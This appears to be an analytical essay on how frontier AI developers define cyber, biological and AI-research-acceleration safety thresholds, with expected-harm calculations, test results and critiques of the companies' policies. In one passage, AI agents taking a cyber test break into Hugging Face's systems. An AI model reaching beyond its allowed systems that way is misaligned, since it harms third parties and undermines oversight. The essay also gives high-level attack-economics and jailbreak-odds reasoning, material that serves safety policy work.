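Google's policy used to include a figure for cost. Version 2.0, from February 2025, had a cyber level for models that help significantly with high-impact attacks and cut their overall cost or resources by a factor of ten or more. Version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced this with a level for models that help enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps that wording.

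The old test was easier to apply, but a tenfold fall in cost might do little harm if few people wanted to carry out the attack. Expected harm is closer to what matters, and both cost and volume affect it. But Google publishes no figure for expected harm, so outsiders can't tell how much cheaper an attack would have to become to reach the threshold.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. An earlier version left the level undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026. Version 3.2, from April, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. Both depend on whether a model would "significantly help" people with certain skills or resources, and neither gives a figure for time or cost.

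### From attempts to expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose translating these different wordings into one quantity. For each type of attack,

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it, summed over all types of attack.

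The measures from earlier sections affect different parts of the formula:

| Measure | Part of the formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | *N* | A budget pays for more attempts |
| Throughput | *N* | More copies can make more attempts in the same time |
| Latency | *P* | An attack may have to finish before defenders fix a flaw |
| Score at a given budget | *P* | Extra computation can make each attempt more likely to succeed |

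Suppose an attacker has $100,000 to spend and each attempt has a 5% chance of success. If human specialists charge $10,000 per attempt, the attacker can make 10 attempts and expect 0.5 successes. If an AI system costs $500 per attempt, the attacker can make 200 attempts and expect 10 successes. A test of skill would show no difference between the specialists and the AI system, since both succeed 5% of the time.

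The attacker may run out of targets before running out of money. With only 40 opportunities, the AI system's expected successes fall from 10 to 2. More generally,

*N* = the smallest of: budget / cost per attempt, throughput × time, and opportunities

With 40 opportunities, the attacker spends only $20,000 on the AI system. The other $80,000 could pay for more computation on each attempt, which might raise *P*. Low cost can therefore increase expected harm even when the attacker can't make more attempts.

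If one success gives the attacker everything they want, the right measure is the chance of at least one success, not the expected number of successes. That chance is 40% with 10 attempts, 87% with 40 and almost 100% with 200. On this measure, the AI system's advantage is about 2.5-fold instead of 20-fold. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but copies of one model share errors, so 200 attempts against the same target might all fail for the same reason.

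Detection limits attempts too. Suppose each attempt carries a 5% chance that somebody catches the attacker and ends the campaign. An attacker who can afford 200 attempts will make only 20 on average, with 1.0 expected success. An attacker who can afford 10 will make about eight, with 0.4. The cheap system still gives an attacker 2.5 times as many expected successes as the expensive one, down from 20 times without detection.

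A shortage of willing attackers would also limit *N*, since most people don't want to attack anybody. But cheap automation lets each willing person make more attempts, and it may let people without the necessary skills try for the first time. Anterola and colleagues warn that the volume of autonomous attacks might come to depend on AI's capabilities rather than the number of attackers. Their estimates treat the extra volume as a fraction of today's attacks, so they could be too low in this respect.

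Those estimates start from about $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, restrictions would have to reduce effective access to about 1.5% of the level under public access. The $1 billion limit comes from California's SB 53 law, which applies it to a single incident, so it is only a rough guide to annual harm. The paper's assumptions about attack volumes, success rates and restrictions are mostly the researchers' own judgements. The method is therefore more useful than the totals, because it shows which quantities need to be measured.

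### Cyber tests against networks and professionals

Some of the best public evidence on *P* comes from a simulated corporate network on which Folkerts and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents. A complete attack takes 32 steps. Anterola and colleagues collected the results:

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Runs that completed all 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
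| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens, except those behind GPT-4o's average, which had 10 million. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Cheaper tokens can therefore raise both *N* and *P*. Partial scores can also mislead. The last two models completed the same number of steps on average, but one finished the attack three times as often.

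OpenAI responded to the results by classing GPT-5.5 as High and adding safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the test network, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for it to cross. A company can still restrict a model without such a threshold, but outsiders then have no earlier commitment to hold the company to.

Anterola and colleagues suggest a common minimum threshold that a model crosses if it completes the whole attack at least once within 100 million tokens, in a number of runs fixed in advance. This threshold is simple to check, but ten runs are too few. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten about 60% of the time, yet a 5% rate was enough for 10 expected successes in the example above. The evaluator would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from that model. Anterola and colleagues put Opus 4.6's success rate below 5%, but ten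 failures are compatible with a rate as high as 26%.

The suggested threshold also leaves out price. A model that needs $10,000 for a successful run and one that needs $500 would cross it at the same success rate. Evaluators could fix this by reporting the cost per completed attack, including the cost of failed runs, next to the success rate.

Direct comparisons with people are rarer. In 2025, Justin Lin and colleagues had ten security professionals and several AI agents search for vulnerabilities in a university network of about 8,000 computers. The team's own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid vulnerabilities and ranked above nine of the ten professionals. One version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 an hour for a professional.

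The hourly cost ratio is about 3.3, but the ratio of costs per vulnerability may differ because agents and people may find different numbers in an hour. About 18% of the agent's reports were wrong. A company using it for defence would have to pay somebody to filter those out, whereas an attacker can often see immediately whether an intrusion worked. Cheap retries therefore help an attacker more than an insurer. But this was an authorised test, so it didn't measure how often real attackers would get caught.

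### OpenAI's Critical finding

OpenAI has paid attention to volume since at least December 2025, when Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* that the company was concerned about models working on their own for longer, because this makes brute-force attacks easier. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity.

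On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all uses of Astra that involve tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work it covers.

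OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer. The threshold was one reason, but OpenAI also paused the training to secure its own infrastructure after a separate incident in which AI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, after concluding that its safeguards were sufficient. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned the safeguards might block legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

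OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains much of the evidence. In a laboratory, OpenAI's experts had Astra look for unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, without giving it ideas or guidance. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some standard protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. Astra took no more than 12 hours to produce a working attack on the operating system.

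These times are hard to compare with human work. Astra could use up to 64 sub-agents at once, so 12 hours might include as many as 768 agent-hours. OpenAI also gives no human times for the same targets. The tests show that Astra can do this work within days, but not how much faster it is than a specialist.

In tests that the security company Irregular ran for OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular estimated that, across all its tests, each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same token price for both models. But Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much at launch, according to the Artificial Analysis comparison described earlier. At those prices, each success cost about 83% as much as with Sol, so a fixed budget would buy about 1.2 times as many successes instead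 of three times as many.

Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's experts reported successes against a hardened browser and operating system. They may have used different standards for "hardened". OpenAI also had to decide how many systems count as "many". The Critical finding was therefore partly a judgement, though the successful attacks on real products make it reasonable.

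OpenAI considered cost and time in its assessment even though the threshold doesn't mention them. It cited Astra's more efficient use of tokens as part of the increase in capability. For each catastrophic scenario, it also asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attacker needs. It doesn't publish how large a reduction would count.

Safeguards also have to withstand repeated attempts. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would get past Astra's refusals at least once about 59% of the time. In another OpenAI test, the model counts as safe only if it resists every attempt within a given budget. Other safeguards, such as monitoring and account bans, limit both the number of tries and what an attacker gains from a successful one.

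### Physical steps in biology

Cyberattacks happen mostly in software, where copies are cheap. A biological attack also needs materials, laboratory work and a way of reaching people. Anterola and colleagues divide such an attack into six stages and multiply the chances of completing each one. Language models have so far helped most with the stages that depend on information.

AI can save at most the cost of the work it takes over, a limit similar to Amdahl's law. Suppose an attempt costs $10,000, with $1,000 for planning and $9,000 for physical work. Even if AI made planning free, a budget of $100,000 would pay for only 11 attempts instead of 10. At a 5% chance of success, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.5 to 0.55. In the cyber example, where AI did all the work, the expected number rose to 10.

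A similar limit applies to success rates. If people already complete a stage 80% of the time, perfect help with that stage can raise the overall chance of success by at most a quarter. Improving a stage that people complete only 5% of the time could have a much larger effect.

The physical stages may be weaker barriers than they look. If a stage can be completed in several ways, an attacker needs only one to work. If three independent options each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27%. Laboratory automation and better practical advice from AI could also make the physical work easier, so Anterola and colleagues regard this protection as temporary.

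They don't estimate expected harm for biology. People can check estimates of *N*, *P* and *h* against experience for cybercrime, but not for sophisticated biological attacks, which are too rare in modern times. Google's expected-harm wording is nearly the same for biology and cyberattacks, but this makes it harder to apply to biology.

Trials of how much AI helps with biological work have mostly measured quality. Anthropic scored laboratory plans written with and without its models. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of two that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance. Anterola and colleagues report no completion times for these trials.

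Some trials have recorded how long participants took. In OpenAI's January 2024 study of GPT-4, 100 biology experts and students answered questions about creating biological threats, and time was one of five measures. Participants with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate and complete answers, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

Trials in a real laboratory can show whether physical work limits how much AI helps. In the summer of 2025, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of those without. This suggests practical work was the main obstacle for novices using the models of that time. The trial provides little evidence about experts or newer models.

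OpenAI's current tests also focus on accuracy. In one test, Astra correctly answered 55.8% of questions about problems in virology experiments, while 36 experts averaged 22.1%. As a precaution, OpenAI treats the model as High for biology. But the test involves no laboratory work and OpenAI reports no human times for it, so it can't show whether Astra would shorten a project from months to weeks or only save an afternoon of reading. Recording the time and cost of each stage would help answer that.

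### Faster defenders and falling prices

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. The $68 billion estimate excludes these defensive uses. About 73% of the estimate comes from phishing and other common attacks, where Anterola and colleagues think AI defences are most mature. If those defences prevented half of the added harm from common attacks, the total would fall to about $43 billion. If they prevented all of it, $18 billion from more skilled attackers would remain.

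In the simple example, defenders would have to cut each attempt's chance of success from 5% to 0.25% to offset the increase from 10 attempts to 200. Finding flaws quickly may not be enough, because users stay vulnerable until they install the fix. Google expects automated defence to help, and gives this as one reason for not recommending even stricter protection of model weights at its cyber threshold. OpenAI planned to give defenders wider access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities after the first tests. Giving defenders access before the public may help them fix flaws before attackers can exploit them.

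A finding based on cost can go out of date as prices fall. If the cost of a given capability falls tenfold a year, the rate mentioned earlier, a $10,000 attempt will cost $500 after about 16 months. The model's skill would be the same, but an attacker with $100,000 could make 20 times as many attempts. Google's policy is to consider a new assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and a price cut alone meets neither condition.

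The price per attempt usually falls over time, so a developer could publish the price at which a model would cross the misuse threshold, estimate when the market will reach it and test again before then. For the same reason, a finding that a model has crossed a threshold should stay true for longer than a finding that it hasn't, though better defences could eventually reverse it. If a model's weights will be downloadable, the developer needs to consider future prices before release, because it can't withdraw copies already downloaded.

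## Applying the measures to thresholds for automated AI research

Thresholds for automated AI research are often defined in terms of speed, whereas thresholds for misuse rarely mention it. The danger from an AI system that does research is indirect, because it could bring more capable models sooner than developers and governments can prepare for them. OpenAI warns that a major acceleration could leave its current oversight unable to find and reduce new risks, including loss of control of the AI system. Anterola and colleagues consider it infeasible to model the expected harm, because automated research on this scale has no precedent, so they base their proposed threshold on the pace of AI progress.

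### What the companies' thresholds require

| Level | What has to happen | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A model is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | OpenAI halts development until it has specified sufficient safeguards |
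| Google, acceleration | AI progress speeds up substantially from historical rates because developers used the model | Security level 3 of the 5 in a scale by the research group RAND |
| Google, automation | A model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost | Security level 4 |
| Anthropic | A model could replace all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles | Anthropic pursues safety goals it has published |

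OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3, which would have to take about four weeks to meet its threshold. Google gives no figure for its acceleration level. Google's automation level and Anthropic's first route both include price, so a model that did the same research at ten times the cost would meet neither.

OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Google kept its acceleration wording in the April 2026 update. It recommends less security for acceleration than for full automation because it expects acceleration to come from models built into a company's workflows, so someone who stole only the model would gain less.

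Anthropic has changed its threshold more. In February 2026, it referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers could take that to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant doubling the pace of progress. The difference is large. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold. Fitting two such years into one would make it grow by a factor of about 81.

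Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the policy compares the pace of progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. To meet the threshold, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling in pace, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

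The companies' thresholds differ in the response they require as well as in speed. OpenAI would have to stop development at its Critical level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. One of these goals is to record critical development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems.

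### Testing for a break in the trend

Outsiders can't easily check any of these levels, so Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, under which a model crosses the threshold if it speeds up AI progress to at least five times the trend for at least three months. This threshold and Anthropic's doubling can involve the same amount of extra progress, even though five times the trend is a much higher rate. Three months at five times the usual pace produce 15 months of progress, and a year at twice the pace produces 24, so each adds 12 months of progress beyond the usual amount.

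The test has three steps:

1. Measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and can take in harder ones as models improve.
2. Calculate the normal yearly gain, *r*₀, over a fixed period such as 2024. If the period moved forward each year, a steady acceleration would raise the baseline too and might never show up as a break.
3. Compare a company's newest leading model with one that it released at least three months earlier.

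If *C* is a model's score and *t* its release date in years, the threshold is

(*C*₂ − *C*₁)/(*t*₂ − *t*₁) ≥ 5*r*₀

Anterola and colleagues tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. In the baseline period, Anthropic had needed 357 days to gain 16 points, between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as before (357/134). To cross the threshold, Mythos Preview would have needed to gain 30 points instead of 16.

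The test can show that progress has sped up, but not why. A company might have bought more chips, for example. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether spending on computation departed from its trend at the same time. They also argue that faster progress may deserve a response whatever its cause, since it brings other dangers closer.

The test also reacts late. Suppose a company releases a model every three months, and its pace of progress jumps to five times normal one month after a release. The next model reflects one month at the old pace and two at the new one, so progress looks only 3.7 times as fast as normal. The test detects the jump when the following model comes out, five months after it happened. By then the company has made progress that would have taken 25 months at the old pace. If the company delays a release, the test detects the jump even later, unless an auditor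 can test models before release.

A company whose pace rose to four times normal and stayed there would never cross the threshold, even though it would make four years of progress every year. A limit on extra progress, such as 12 extra months within any 12-month period, would cover this case. A company would reach that limit after a year at twice the normal pace, four months at four times or three months at five times. By that measure, Mythos Preview produced about 7 extra months of progress in 4.4 months.

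### Why faster work need not mean equally faster progress

Suppose a research cycle, from an idea to a tested improvement, takes ten weeks. Researchers spend six weeks writing code and analysing results, a week and a half waiting for free chips, a week and a half waiting for training runs to finish, and a week deciding what to try and what to keep. If an AI system does the coding and analysis 30 times as fast, the speed that Lifland and Jurkovic require of a superhuman coder, those six weeks shrink to 0.2 and the whole cycle takes 4.2 weeks.

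AI has made 60% of the work 30 times as fast, but the cycle only 2.4 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding and analysis couldn't raise that above 2.5. A fivefold speedup requires changes to the other parts:

| Change, added to those above it | Weeks per cycle | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and analysis are 30 times as fast | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Waiting time for chips halves | 3.45 | 2.9 |
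| Training runs take half as long | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Decisions take a day instead of a week | 1.9 | 5.3 |

Chips may be a tighter limit than the table suggests. A cycle that runs 2.4 times as fast also needs 2.4 times as many experiments a month. If the chips are already busy, the queue for them will grow and cancel some of the gain. To avoid this, the company would have to buy more chips, or AI would have to make each experiment use less chip time, catch bugs before a run starts or pick experiments that are more likely to work.

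OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some evidence that chips are in short supply. When the company restricted work on Astra in August, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other uses ready for it.

Researchers can shorten the wait for training runs by testing ideas on smaller models, stopping unpromising runs early or speeding up the training code, as contestants do in the NanoGPT speedrun. But an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one, so they eventually have to test it at full size.

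Human judgement is the easiest limit to remove, because a company can let AI make more of the decisions. It is also the riskiest to remove, because the people making these decisions are often the ones who would notice that something was wrong. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

A faster cycle may not speed up progress by the same factor either, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. If progress grew with the square root of the number of cycles completed per year, making the cycle 5.3 times as fast would make progress only 2.3 times as fast. Better models could offset this by speeding up the next round of research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further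 acceleration over the next year.

### What the 2026 figures count

Anthropic, OpenAI and METR have published figures that all seem to describe faster research, but they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 26% | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude led in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models |
| Over 45 times | Code contributed per Anthropic engineer per day in the third quarter, compared with 2024 |
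| 3.1 days | Agents' running time per day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation in mid-August, in eight-hour days |
| 2 times | People's own estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work in March |
| 1.9 times | Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with its earlier pace |

Only the last row measures progress in AI itself.

In September, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26% of research work, up from under 1% in February. Claude works under human supervision even when it leads. If Claude did that 26% instantly and the other work took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the real effect could be larger. The estimate measures who led the work, not how long it took or whether it improved a model.

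The 45-fold increase in code, from Anthropic's October securities filing, is even harder to convert. METR researcher Kwa (2026) analysed an earlier figure, an eightfold increase in the code Anthropic's staff merged per day between 2021–2024 and the second quarter. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even instantaneous coding would let them finish only twice as many projects and write only twice as much code. The eightfold increase therefore means either that research can use more code per project or that much of the new code adds little.

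Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. The assumption is doubtful because AI makes it easy to write long programs, extra tests and code for experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. Some of that code is useful, but a line of it is probably worth less than a line that somebody had to write by hand.

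OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days measures the agents' running time. Eight hours spent on a failed idea add as much to the total as eight hours that lead to a discovery. Kahn's Fortune article, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), describes the figure as more than three days of "research output", which OpenAI did not measure. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown as well.

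OpenAI's data on whether agents succeed are more relevant. From January to July, success rates generally rose across tasks of different lengths. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with its measures of activity, but it doesn't estimate that pace, so outsiders can't tell from its account how close the company is to its fivefold threshold.

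Surveys can measure how much AI helps without counting code, but people judge this badly. In the survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial in which developers misjudged the effect. In a separate review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

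### Whether Anthropic has doubled its pace

METR produced the 1.9-fold estimate after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

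Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Its staff were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. But the benchmarks consist mostly of well-specified tasks, so progress on less structured work may have sped up less.

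The interval includes 2, so the scores alone can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. They do show that its pace is well short of five times the earlier rate. People who have studied the evidence disagree about the doubling:

- In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. That version also called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2.
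- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.
- Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's public report and concluded that Anthropic had crossed it.
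- On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and not on what it had observed from current models.

Anthropic could do this because its policy covers a doubling that it observes or expects, which makes an earlier response possible. In the same filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only afterwards. The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that, to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

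Anthropic could make such decisions easier to check by stating in advance how it will treat uncertain results. It could, for example, treat the threshold as crossed unless the whole confidence interval lies below 2. METR's interval would then have triggered the response without any forecast. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a policy framework on the pace of development.

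### Whether OpenAI's level comes too late

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's Critical level takes effect too late, that the company decides for itself whether a model has reached it, and that nobody can measure it because OpenAI hasn't defined a "generational improvement" or "several months".

The criticism about timing is largely right. The post estimates that a company could make about three years' worth of progress before reaching the level. Six months at five times the normal pace would account for 30 months of that. A gradual acceleration would allow more. If the pace of progress doubled every year, its three-month average would take about 2.4 years to reach five times the starting pace. By then the company would have made progress that would have taken 6.4 years at the starting pace. A twofold threshold would take effect after 1.1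 years, when the company had made 1.7 years' worth of progress.

OpenAI's High level provides an earlier warning, but it requires OpenAI only to strengthen security. The Critical level's other indicator, a superhuman research scientist, might also be met before the fivefold speedup. However, OpenAI doesn't say how much better, faster or cheaper than a person such a system must be.

A higher threshold also makes some sense for a more drastic response. A false alarm at OpenAI's Critical level would stop development, while one at Anthropic's threshold would mainly bring extra security and safety work. OpenAI could keep the fivefold level for halting development and add a twofold level with milder requirements.

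The post instead proposes that development halt when METR's 50% time horizon, measured by an independent body, passes two months. This is a leading measure because a model can have the ability before anyone has used it to speed up research. Growing from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one working week to eight weeks would take three doublings, or about 11 months at the recent rate.

Because METR's human times are uncertain, that date could be about four months earlier or later. Anterola and colleagues rejected the time horizon for their own test because METR's tasks were becoming too easy for the best models. METR has since added longer tasks.

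A long time horizon doesn't guarantee faster research, either. A model could have a time horizon of over two months but cost more than the researchers it replaced. It could also speed up the research cycle in the example to only 2.4 times its old speed, because chips, training runs and decisions would still take as long.

The two-month limit on the horizon also would not necessarily give more warning. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had nearly doubled at a time when the longest published horizons were about a working week. A twofold limit on progress may therefore take effect well before the two-month limit, even though progress is a lagging measure and the horizon is a leading one. How early a threshold takes effect depends on where the developer sets it as well as on what it measures.

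Lagging measures cover every bottleneck at once. Evaluators don't need to know whether coding, chips or judgement holds research back, because the newest model's score reflects all of them. A large, sustained jump is also hard to dismiss as a false alarm, which is why Anterola and colleagues consider their test a minimum that every company should accept. But a lagging measure detects acceleration too late to prevent it. Developers could use the time horizon to decide when to prepare safeguards, and measured progress to set the latest point at which those safeguards are required.

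The criticism that OpenAI judges itself is the hardest to answer. According to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked risk in GPT-5.5's system card for which OpenAI used no outside evaluators. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can evaluate this risk, but also that a developer can keep the evidence from the public. An independent evaluator would need the right to publish its evidence, or at least to show it to a regulator.
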